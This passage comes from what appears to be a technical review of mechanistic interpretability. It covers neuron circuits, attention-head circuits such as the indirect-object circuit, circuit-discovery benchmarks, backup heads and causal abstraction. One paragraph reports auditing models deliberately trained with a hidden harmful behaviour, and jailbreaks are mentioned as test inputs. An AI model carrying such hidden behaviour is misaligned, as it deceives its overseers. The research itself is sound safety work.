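Here h is the residual stream, and g and u are the neuron's two lists of input weights. SiLU is close to zero when its input is strongly negative, which shuts the gate. When the gate is open, the activation can be positive or negative, depending on u · h. The neuron adds its output vector, a fixed list of numbers, to the stream when the activation is positive and subtracts it when the activation is negative. Researchers call the two signs the neuron's poles and often describe each one separately, because different kinds of input can produce them.

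### Verb agreement with 200 neurons

Arora and colleagues tested whether neurons really are worse units than SAE features for finding circuits. Their subject-verb agreement task uses four kinds of unfinished sentence. The simplest is "The parents", which should be followed by "are". In "The athlete that the managers", the next verb should agree with the nearer noun, while in "The athlete that the managers like" it should agree with the farther one. The fourth kind is "The secretaries near the cars". The researchers paired each sentence with one whose subject was singular instead of plural, or the reverse. For each kind, they used 300 pairs to choose a circuit and 40 others to test it.

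The researchers ran the task on Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 459,000 neurons. The candidate units included neuron activations, individual coordinates of the MLP outputs, and features from SAEs with eight times as many features as the layer has dimensions. They ranked the units by their estimated effect on the logit difference, kept the highest-ranked ones, and mean-ablated the rest. They then measured faithfulness and completeness for circuits of different sizes.

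Circuits made of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP output coordinates. Earlier comparisons had used the output coordinates to represent neurons, so they had tested units without a privileged basis. Arora and colleagues hypothesize that the privileged basis of neuron activations explains the difference in size.

The neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than the SAE features did. The researchers closed this gap by changing how they estimated each unit's effect. At first they had used integrated gradients, which averages the gradient at several points (ten in this case) between the activations on the two prompts. They replaced it with a method called RelP:

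score of v = (v − v′) × gradient of m with respect to v, in a linearised model

where v and v′ are the unit's activations on the two prompts and m is the logit difference. The linearised model treats three quantities as constants, fixed at their values on the current prompt: the attention weights, the divisor in each normalisation step, and the fraction by which SiLU scales its input. Its output is the same as the original model's, but its gradients are different.

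The change matters most where the ordinary gradient is misleading. SiLU reaches its lowest value, −0.28, at an input of about −1.28. The slope there is zero, so the ordinary gradient attributes none of the output to the input. RelP treats the scaling fraction, 0.22 here, as a constant, so the input's contribution is −1.28 × 0.22 = −0.28, which equals the output. A second rule covers gated neurons, which multiply two numbers. If the numbers are 3 and 4, multiplying each by its gradient gives 12, for a total of 24, but their product is only 12. RelP halves both gradients, so each number contributes 6 and the total is 12.

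With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, matching the performance of SAE features. RelP needs only one backward pass. The researchers ran the final test on the original model, so errors in the linearised model could not have inflated the score. They also repeated the experiment without paired sentences, because researchers seldom have such pairs for behaviours that matter in practice. The neuron circuits were still considerably smaller than the alternatives. Results on two Gemma 2 models were consistent with these findings.

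The 200 neurons account only for the difference between singular and plural, because Arora and colleagues used mean ablation. The researchers also counted one neuron at two positions in the sentence as two units. A list of neurons shows little about how they work together, and the connections were much less sparse. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, the researchers needed about 100,000 connections, a tenth of the candidates, to exceed 80% faithfulness.

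These results seem to contradict Ameisen and colleagues, who found that transcoders did substantially better than neurons, but they had selected neurons by the strength of their activation. Arora and colleagues object that nobody had run the simplest comparison, tracing the circuit by the same gradient method with neurons in place of transcoder features. The objection is reasonable, because a weakly active neuron can affect the output much more than a strongly active one. It doesn't establish which method would do better on the measures that Ameisen and colleagues used.

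### The Texas step without a dictionary

Arora and colleagues also repeated the test of whether a model works out "Texas" before answering "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and 50 questions about state capitals. For the Dallas question, RelP gave 257 neurons a high score. The researchers chose 23 of these whose automatically written descriptions seemed meaningful and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". These match the groups Lindsey and colleagues found with transcoder features in a different model.

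To test the groups, the researchers multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4. Every group except "state" changed the model's answer, and the changes matched the labels. For example, when they suppressed the Texas neurons, the model named the capitals of other states. They could also switch the most likely answer from the capital to the state in most of the dataset's questions by changing the activation of just one neuron in the "say a capital" group.

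This is good evidence that neurons can reveal an intermediate step, but the neurons match their labels less closely than the diagram suggests. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston and the other to various places in Texas. One of the three "say Austin" neurons has the description "words ending in 'un'". The researchers also chose the 23 neurons because their descriptions made sense, and left out more than 230 other high-scoring neurons. Lindsey and colleagues replaced Texas with California and got "Sacramento", which is a more demanding test than suppressing Texas and getting some other capital.

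### A second look at the cat and the car

Nick Cammarata helped discover the examples that had turned the field against using individual neurons as the unit of analysis. In October 2026, by then at the AI company Goodfire, he published an essay arguing that he and his colleagues had misread those examples. He presents the argument as a working hypothesis.

Cammarata now explains the cat-and-car neuron as detecting a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's report on the essay. In the second example, he argues that the car isn't stored in the combination of dog neurons, because no later neuron reads that combination to retrieve it. He adds that, as far as he knows, nobody has published another circuit of the same kind.

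If the V-shape explanation is right, the neuron should respond to V shapes that belong to neither a cat nor a car, and only weakly to a cat whose face shows no V shape. Experiments could test both predictions. Without such tests, the explanation is a plausible story devised after the fact, since one can find something in common between almost any two images.

Cammarata's claim about InceptionV1's last layer is better supported. Researchers who first studied that layer could interpret almost none of its neurons. Cammarata retrained the model with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the smaller ones, a single neuron responded to many kinds of car, while in the larger ones separate neurons responded to particular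 kinds.

This is evidence against a simple version of the superposition argument. If networks pack unrelated concepts together when they run out of neurons, the smaller versions should contain more arbitrary mixtures, but Cammarata found broader categories instead. However, an image classifier has to distinguish a fixed set of categories, while a language model has to handle far more. The result shows that a network can have readable neurons at many sizes, but not that networks in general do.

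Cammarata's preliminary estimate for the language model Qwen3-32B is that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and about 7% have two related jobs. He and his colleagues do not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. He thinks most apparent mixtures arise through what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron's role expands during training. In his example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

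As Cammarata says, the 90% figure depends heavily on what counts as one job. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and counting those weak responses could give it three topics instead of one. He also warns that tools can make a neuron with one job seem to have several. The Titanic neuron often fired when "boat" was about to come next, but the tool analyzed only earlier text, so these cases seemed unrelated.

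Other researchers describe much the same behaviour as polysemanticity, so the disagreement is partly about names. *NeuronScope* (2026), which calls the problem widespread, introduces a system that sorts the texts activating a neuron into groups by meaning. The resulting explanations matched the neuron's activations better than explanations written in a single pass. To separate the two views, researchers would need to test whether the meanings that share a neuron are related more often than chance would predict.

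### Goodfire's measurements

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) followed Cammarata's essay with measurements of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each MLP layer in such a model contains many small groups of neurons called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them.

They first tested how many neurons matter at once. For each token, they set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero, which raised the model's loss (a measure of its prediction error) by 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. This suggests that researchers can ignore most of the weak responses that make a neuron look like a mixture.

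The second question was how many roles a neuron has. Researchers usually answer it by comparing the texts that activate the neuron. Tigges and colleagues instead traced which earlier neurons drove it and which later ones used its output, then grouped similar cases into what they call modes. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that had overwhelmingly more effect than the rest. One neuron, for instance, has a main role related to Colorado and a rare one related to tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

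Grouping texts by circuit has an advantage over grouping them by topic, because two texts that look unrelated can activate a neuron for the same reason. But any direction might have just as few modes, in which case the result would not show that neurons are special. The study therefore runs the same analysis on a baseline of random directions, which are randomly chosen mixtures of neurons. The case for individual neurons requires these mixtures to have more modes than single neurons do. Szegedy and colleagues made the same comparison by looking at images.

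Finally, the researchers had AI agents experiment on neurons and write a short description of each. They tested the descriptions in three ways:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| A model reads the description and predicts whether the neuron will fire in a passage | 95% accuracy against random text |
| A model simulates the neuron's strong activations, token by token, in place of the real ones | Recovers 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating the neuron |
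| A model writes text meant to activate the neuron | Stronger activations than any in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text |

The first result is weaker than it sounds, because telling a passage about Colorado from a random one is easy, and a description could pass while missing most of the detail. Accuracy can also mislead when a neuron seldom fires. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in one passage out of 1,000, and the prediction is right 95% of the time whether it fires or not. In 100,000 passages, the model would correctly identify 95 of the 100 in which the neuron fires strongly and wrongly flag about 5,000 others.

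The other two tests are harder to pass with a vague description. Activating a neuron more strongly than anything in a large body of text does requires a fairly precise description of what activates it. The simulation test shows that the description captures activity the rest of the network uses, which predicting the activations alone would not show. But this test applies only to strong activations.

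All of this also depends on which documents and prompts the study used, a question raised in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026). The post argues that interpretability is most useful for anticipating behaviour in new situations. It suggests testing the descriptions on invented patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, on gibberish and on jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). It also proposes that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt does. For example, a description of a Colorado neuron may not meet that standard on a text about Denver.

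### Sparse in share, large in number

Goodfire's sparsity figure comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested whether it holds across 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The study measured how many neurons each model needed on each token to keep its loss from rising by more than 2.9%.

The share of neurons needed fell as models grew, from 37.9% to 21.5% in the Gemma 3 family. That supports Goodfire's view. But larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed still rose:

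| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

These models are all dense, meaning that they send every token through all their neurons. The mixture-of-experts design may have made Goodfire's figure look better. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. If the shared expert's neurons are counted too, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons rather than 7.8%. When all the neurons are ranked together, it needs 12%.

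The router can also make neurons look more selective than they are, because it sends each expert only some of the tokens. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. This suggests that much of the selectivity in those models came from the sorting. Nobody has run this check on the model that Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

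These numbers are far higher than the 200 neurons that sufficed for verb agreement because the test was more demanding. Arora and colleagues needed only enough neurons to reproduce one grammatical contrast, with all the others held at their averages. The table shows how many are needed to preserve the whole prediction with the others set to zero, which disrupts the model more. So a person can hope to read the circuit for one narrow behaviour, at least with good descriptions of its neurons, but explaining everything a large model does on a single token would take hundreds of thousands of descriptions.

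### What a neuron writes

Most descriptions of a neuron are based on the texts that make it fire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) look at its output instead. They start from the fact that a neuron always adds a multiple of the same output vector to the residual stream, so its inputs can change only the size and sign of what it adds.

They interpret this vector with the J-lens, the Jacobian lens from the work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The lens has one direction for each token, and here they apply it to a single neuron's output vector rather than to a whole layer's activations. A high reading for "John" means that the neuron promotes "John" when its activation is positive. When the activation is negative, the neuron subtracts the vector, so the readings change sign.

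One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fires on a prompt about a password-cracking program, John the Ripper, and on another about the author of the fourth Gospel, John. In both cases, the neuron promotes "John". Its existing description, which an automated system wrote from the texts that activate it, doesn't mention John.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Contributing both at once is the more damaging form of polysemanticity, because later layers would receive an unwanted concept along with the right one. A neuron can pass this test even if it fires for many reasons, so the result is consistent with older findings about what activates neurons, though those findings may matter less than researchers thought. But the J-lens is limited to single-token concepts, so it reveals little about a neuron whose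 output does something else, such as helping a later attention head find the right position.

The same researchers tested a second objection, that a vector's meaning changes from layer to layer. They moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the network. This is partly expected because the residual stream is a running sum, so a vector added at layer 10 is still present at layer 15 unless something cancels it. The finding is still useful because it means researchers can compare neurons in different layers without translating between them.

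The third objection is that facts are spread across many neurons, and the results partly support it. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, because the model could recall the fact by several paths. No single neuron holds the fact, then, but the neurons on those paths generally stood for concepts related to it, so a fact can be distributed and still be readable.

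### What neurons have yet to explain

Several researchers who commented on Cammarata's essay thought he had claimed too much. *Media Monitor* gives three responses from MIT Technology Review's report. Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and argued that the essay would give the public an unrealistic idea of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall picture significantly. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026), he also objected that the essay stretches the word "readable" too far.

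These comments came before the November studies, which partly answer the charge that the case was only a hunch. The studies do less to address Hilton's criticism. A description of every neuron would still be a list of parts, and the best-documented neuron circuits cover verb agreement and state capitals, tasks whose steps a researcher could have guessed in advance. Nobody has used neuron circuits to explain a complex behaviour, such as planning a long piece of work or deciding to deceive someone. The first limitation Arora and colleagues list is that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They call for better ways of grouping neurons, which would bring back some of the work that studying individual neurons was supposed to avoid.

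The closest thing to a counterexample comes from models that researchers deliberately trained to behave badly. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron in such models with the same neuron before the extra training, which helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour. Neurons also detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. These results are useful in practice, but researchers can find the neurons behind a behaviour without knowing how those neurons produce it. The comparison also needs a copy of the model from before the behaviour appeared.

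Readable neurons would not eliminate superposition either. Each layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons writing to a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, so their output vectors must overlap even if every neuron has a single clear function. To find out what the stream contains at a given point, researchers would still have to separate the overlapping parts, which is what SAEs attempt.

Cammarata accepts that his finding is not a full solution and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. How neurons combine with other components matters too. In the verb-agreement experiment, 200 neurons were enough only because the attention heads were still working and carrying the grammatical number of "secretaries" forward to "cars".

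## The case for attention heads joined in circuits

Neurons work on one token position at a time, so any behaviour that depends on earlier text also depends on attention heads. Researchers who study circuits argue that a function such as finding the name that appears only once in a sentence belongs to several connected heads and layers, not to any one of them. They therefore map a subgraph of the network. Its nodes are components, usually heads and MLP layers, and its edges are connections through which one component reads what another has written to the residual stream.

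### Where a head reads and what it copies

Write x(d) for the residual stream at the current token, and x(s) for the stream at that token or an earlier one. A head computes

score(d, s) = x(d)ᵀ W_QK x(s) / √k

output(d) = sum over s of A(d, s) · W_OV x(s)

Here k is the length of the head's query, and A(d, s) is the attention weight, which the softmax function computes from the scores. The query-key matrix W_QK sets where the head reads, and the value-output matrix W_OV sets what it copies. An earlier component can therefore change which name a head copies without changing how the head copies names.

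Induction heads, which continue a sequence that has appeared before, show why the wiring matters. Rai and colleagues use a text that contains the tokens "Mr D urs ley" and later repeats "Mr D", so that the next token should be "urs". The model needs two heads for this:

1. At "urs", a previous token head attends to "D" and adds to the stream the information that the token before "urs" was "D".
2. At the second "D", an induction head in a later layer has a query that matches this information. It attends to "urs" and copies it, which raises the logit of "urs".

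Suppose the text is "Mr D urs ley Mr D", and the induction head's score is 3 at "urs" and 0 at the other five positions. The softmax then gives "urs" a weight of e³ / (e³ + 5), or 80%. Without the previous token head, nothing at "urs" would mark it as the token that followed "D". The heads in a layer run in parallel, so the two heads must be in different layers.

### The indirect object circuit

The best-known circuit comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. The model gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name in 99.3% of cases, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

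A simple procedure solves the task: list the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues found 26 heads, in seven classes, that carry out roughly this procedure:

| Class | Where it attends | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | From the second "John" to the first | The position of the first "John", as a sign of repetition |
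| Previous token heads | From "went" to the first "John" | The information that "John" came before "went" |
| Induction heads | From the second "John" to "went" | The position of the first "John" again |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | From the final "to" to the second "John" | A signal that steers the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | From the final "to" to "Mary" | The name "Mary", which raises its logit |
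| Negative name mover heads | From the final "to" to the names | The opposite of the name, which lowers its logit |
| Backup name mover heads | Mostly from the final "to" to the names | A name, chiefly when the name movers are out of action |

The researchers found these heads by working backwards from the output with a technique called path patching. Ordinary activation patching changes a head's output for everything downstream, so it doesn't show whether the head affects the answer directly or through another head. Path patching changes only the head's input to a chosen receiver. The researchers ran the model on the original sentence, but replaced the head's contribution to that receiver with its contribution when the model ran on a sentence containing three unrelated names. The change could reach the receiver through the residual stream and the MLPs, but not through other heads. Everything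 after the receiver then ran as normal.

With the final logits as the receiver, three heads stood out for pushing the answer towards "Mary". To check that these "name movers" copy names in general, the researchers applied each head's W_OV to the stream at various names. The name was among the five highest-scoring tokens in over 95% of cases, against less than 20% for an average head. The researchers then found four S-inhibition heads by making the name movers' queries the receiver, and found the heads before those by making the S-inhibition heads' values the receiver.

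Another experiment tested what the earliest heads pass on. When the researchers patched in outputs from sentences where the first "John" was in a different position, the drop in logit difference was at least 88% as large as the drop from patching the S-inhibition heads. Outputs from sentences with a different name in the same position had less than 8% of that effect. The duplicate token and induction heads therefore mainly pass on the name's position rather than the name itself. This is much stronger evidence than attention patterns alone, because the hypothesis predicted which of the two changes would matter.

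### How much of the behaviour the circuit explains

Mean-ablating every head outside the circuit lowered the average logit difference by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the full model's performance. A simpler circuit, without the backup and negative heads, matched the full model's performance about as closely, so this measure of faithfulness could not show which circuit was the better account.

To separate them, Wang and colleagues used a stricter notion of completeness than the score defined earlier. If K is any set of heads in the circuit, removing K should affect the circuit and the full model equally, so this difference should be small:

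incompleteness(K) = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

When the same set of heads, K, was removed from both the circuit and the full model, their logit differences stayed close if K was chosen at random or was a whole class of heads. A simpler circuit did clearly worse on these tests. But a search for the most damaging K found sets that made the circuit and the model differ by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. Every head in the circuit is relevant, contributing at least 1% in some setting, but the circuit does not predict how the model behaves when arbitrary parts are missing. It also leaves out the MLPs. Removing any one of them after the first did little harm, but removing all of those at once destroyed the behaviour.

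The circuit suggested a way to make the model fail. If the model rules out a name because it is repeated, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" made the model rank the wrong name higher 23% of the time, compared with only 0.4% when the added sentence repeated "John" instead. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of this attack without knowing the circuit.

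### Automating the search

Tracing a circuit by hand takes a long time. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduced an algorithm, ACDC, that carries out the patching experiments systematically. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, and *CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents a software toolkit, describe the procedure:

1. Draw the network as a graph, with components as nodes and flows of information as edges.
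2. Start at the output and work back towards the input.
3. Patch each edge and measure how much the output changes, usually by the KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions.
4. Remove the edge for good if the change is within a set tolerance, and keep it otherwise.

The edges that survive form the circuit. ACDC recovered most of the indirect object circuit that had been found by hand. However, its result can depend on the order it tries the edges in. Suppose either of two heads, A and B, is enough to produce the answer. If ACDC tries A first, it finds no change and removes A, then keeps B because removing B as well would destroy the behaviour. If it tries B first, it keeps A instead. This is one way that different but interchangeable circuits can arise.

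Edge attribution patching (EAP) avoids running a separate experiment for each edge. It applies the gradient estimate described earlier to connections:

score(u→v) = (change in u's output between the two prompts) · (gradient of m with respect to v's input)

EAP-IG replaces the single gradient with integrated gradients, the averaging method described earlier. Suppose the output stays at zero until an activation reaches 0.5 and then rises with a slope of 2. Moving the activation from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1. The slope is 0 at the start and 2 at the end, so a single gradient gives an estimate of either 0 or 2. Averaging the slopes at 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875 gives the correct value of 1.

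### How the methods rank

To compare methods on equal terms, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, set up the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. It covers indirect objects, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours and school science questions, in four models from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. A method ranks the components, and the benchmark measures the faithfulness f of circuits containing between 0.1% and 100% of the network. It then summarises the results in two scores, where k is the circuit's share of the network:

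CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

CPR, the circuit performance ratio, is higher when circuits do the task better. CMD, the circuit-model distance, is 0 when circuits of every size match the full model. The two measures can give very different results. For example, if f is 2 at half of the sizes and 0 at the other half, CPR is 1, as it would be for a perfect match, but CMD is also 1, which is very poor.

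On the indirect object task, the CMD scores (lower is better) were:

| Method | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Exact patching of every edge | 0.02 | 0.49 |

EAP-IG did best on average across the benchmark. Exact patching's poor result on Qwen is surprising, since EAP-IG only approximates it. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for exact patching because it is so slow, and this may partly explain the poor result. They also point out that exact patching tests edges one at a time, so it may not predict what happens when many are removed at once.

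Later entries improved on these scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports gains from averaging several methods' rankings and from discarding edges whose estimated effect changed sign between samples. For GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, one combined method had a CPR of 2.43, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG.

The current leader is Matryoshka Attribution (MAttr), introduced in a 2026 paper of the same name by Arora, Acharya and colleagues. It gives each component an adjustable score. At each training step, it draws a circuit size at random, keeps the highest-scoring components, and largely replaces the activations of the rest with those from another prompt. Gradient descent then adjusts the scores to preserve the original behaviour. MAttr's average CPR on the benchmark's secret test set was 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up.

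A score of 5.6 means that the circuits favoured the right answer several times as strongly as the full model does, so they cannot be close copies of it. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that CPR rewards this kind of overshoot and that large circuits dominate the score. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, October 2026) compared MAttr's published circuits with those from its own method, JuntaLearner, on the public test set. The average CMD was about 0.92 for MAttr and about 0.24 for JuntaLearner. Random circuits score about 0.7, so MAttr did worse than chance by this measure. However, overshoot does not explain all of MAttr's lead, because it still had the better faithfulness score when the researchers capped f at 1 and gave small circuits more weight.

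*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD penalises methods for finding components that work against the right answer, because including those components early makes small circuits perform badly.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also measured how much damage removing a circuit does to its own task, and how much of that remains after subtracting the average damage to other tasks. The following scores, for attention heads only, are averages over fifteen combinations of model and task, with small circuits counting more. Higher is better in every column:

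| Method | Faithfulness | Damage to the task | Damage minus harm to other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Exact patching, one head at a time | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| EAP | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| MAttr | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| EAP-IG | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.29 |

JuntaLearner's advantage over exact patching here is mainly speed on large models. It took about 15 minutes on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 97 for exact patching. EAP-IG often ranked the same heads highly for different tasks, so removing its circuits damaged abilities they were not supposed to explain. The best method therefore depends on whether the researcher wants to reproduce a behaviour, match the model, or disable one behaviour without damaging others.

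### Backup heads

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had started to copy "Mary" to the output, and the researchers called the eight most influential ones "backup name movers". They suspected that dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, had made the model robust to missing parts.

Backups are a serious problem for any method that scores heads one at a time. The name movers look unimportant because the backups compensate for their loss, and the backups look unimportant because they do little while the name movers are working. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the backups, scored by themselves, had a larger effect than the name movers (0.74 against 0.14). When they also held downstream components at their original values to prevent compensation, the name movers had the larger effect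 (1.16 against 0.60).

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove that a fully dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant head if one measures each head only in the intact model. Their method takes a known set of primary heads, S, and scores every other head u by

growth(u) = effect of removing u when S is already gone − effect of removing u when S is present

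A method for finding backup heads was tested on the 141 heads that remain in GPT-2 small after the name movers are removed. It ranked a documented backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best standard attribution score. Removing other sets of three heads, with similar damage to the model, lowered the figure to about 40%, so the method was not just detecting heads that matter in any damaged model. Adding the heads it found to an incomplete circuit cut the circuit's incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24.

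This largely answers the objection when researchers already know the primary heads, but they have to find those heads first. JuntaLearner does not require a list of primary heads, because it patches heads in groups, starting with large groups and moving to smaller ones. Training this way did better than training on single heads in all three models tested. Holding downstream heads fixed worked well in the name mover example but lowered every score on GPT-2 and Llama.

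### Results that depend on the method of removal

Wang and colleagues found that setting heads' outputs to zero gave noisy results, so they replaced the outputs with averages over sentences with three unrelated names. Averages over the original sentences would have preserved the information that one name is repeated. In the benchmark, EAP's distance on GPT-2 small was 0.03 when it used activations from a paired prompt and 0.29 when it used averages. This comparison favours paired prompts because the final test also uses them.

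The direction of the patch matters too. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that noising and denoising measure different quantities:

noising effect = denoising effect + interaction

The interaction is the part of a head's effect that depends on the rest of the model. It is positive when the behaviour requires both the head and the rest of the model, and negative when either alone is enough. Heimersheim and Nanda's small circuits show these two cases. In the indirect object circuit, the interaction was positive for an S-inhibition head, which depends on the name movers, and negative for a name mover, which has backups.

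As a result, noising understates the effects of backup heads, while denoising gives duplicate token and previous token heads effects close to zero. The two methods' rankings of heads had a correlation of 0.996 for verb agreement, where the paired prompts differ by one word, but only 0.15 for indirect objects in GPT-2 medium. In GPT-2 small, patching all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68, while patching only the circuit's 26 heads lowered it by about 4.7. With every head patched, no information about the original names can reach the final position, so the two names should have equal logits. The larger drop from patching only the circuit implies that the other heads, on their own, give the wrong name a higher logit.

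Researchers must also decide which connections to keep when they test a circuit. Many evaluations keep all the outgoing connections of every component in the circuit, not just the ones that the algorithm selected. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, used the ACDC algorithm to find circuits for a copying task in five models. Keeping all the outgoing connections raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A high score under that rule is therefore weak evidence that the algorithm selected the right connections.

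None of this makes circuits arbitrary, since the experiments on position signals would be hard to explain if the heads had no such role.

### One head, several jobs

Induction heads copy the next token in the "Mr D urs ley" example, but in the indirect object circuit they supply a position. A label based on one task can therefore miss what a head does in another. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) developed a method called ACC++ in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* to find out what a head is responding to on a particular prompt. It explains why a head attends where it does, which attribution graphs originally left out.

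The method rewrites W_QK as a list of paired directions, u_k and v_k, with strengths σ_k. Leaving out the scaling factor, the attention score becomes

score(d, s) = sum over k of (x(d) · u_k) σ_k (v_k · x(s))

Each earlier component's output along one of these directions is a candidate signal. ACC++ ranks the signals by their estimated effect on the attention weight and removes them, strongest first, until the weight falls below a threshold. It then repeats the process for the heads that produced the removed signals. The method takes one run of the model and doesn't need a second prompt.

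In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clear groups according to the order of the names. Name mover 9.9 (head 9 in layer 9, counting from zero) belonged to both groups but received very different signals in each. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads marked "Kelly" as the second item in a pair. S-inhibition head 8.6 wrote a matching signal at "to", and 9.9 attended to "Kelly". In "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", the answer is the first name, so this signal would lead to the wrong name, and the model relied on more general cues about parallel structure instead.

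Head 9.9 copies a name in both cases, so this is better evidence that one head can serve two mechanisms than that it does two unrelated things. Its label still fits, but a diagram that averages over both kinds of sentence hides the difference between the mechanisms. Franco and colleagues found a similar pattern across English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, with the model reusing the same components while many of the signals were specific to a language.

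The signals are only partly readable. An automated test found a meaningful description for 63% of them in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. Passing the test means only that the description fits better than chance, and a language model judged the fit.

Franco and colleagues also traced how Gemma-2 2B names the capital of the state containing Dallas. Late in the network, an MLP's output led one head to attend from the final word to "Dallas" and move "Austin" to the final word's position. The trace identifies the heads involved, which the transcoder graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku did not. But ACC++ does not trace what causes an MLP to write a signal, so if an MLP in Gemma produced "Texas" from "Dallas", the trace would not show how.

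## The case for variables of an algorithm held in subspaces

Atticus Geiger, Christopher Potts, Thomas Icard and their colleagues start from a proposed algorithm, then look for the part of the network's activations that plays the role of each variable in the algorithm. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this order "what-then-where". Circuit researchers usually start from the network's components and work out what each one does. The part that plays a variable's role is usually a subspace, a group of directions in a layer, so a variable does not have to belong to any particular neuron or head.

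Their standard example is the hierarchical equality task, which psychologists have used to test relational reasoning in children and chimpanzees. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is true if both pairs match or neither does:

y = ((x1 = x2) = (x3 = x4))

For example, the answer is true for (A, A, B, B) and for (A, B, C, D), but false for (A, B, C, C). The obvious algorithm first checks whether the left and right pairs each match, then compares the two results. But a network could keep track of the individual objects and leave all the comparisons to the last step. Both methods always give the right answer, so we can't tell from accuracy which one a network uses.

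### What counts as a match

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, treat the network and the algorithm as two causal models, each a set of variables with a rule for computing every variable from others. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if intervening on either one has corresponding effects. Formally,

τ(result of running L under i) = result of running H under ω(i)

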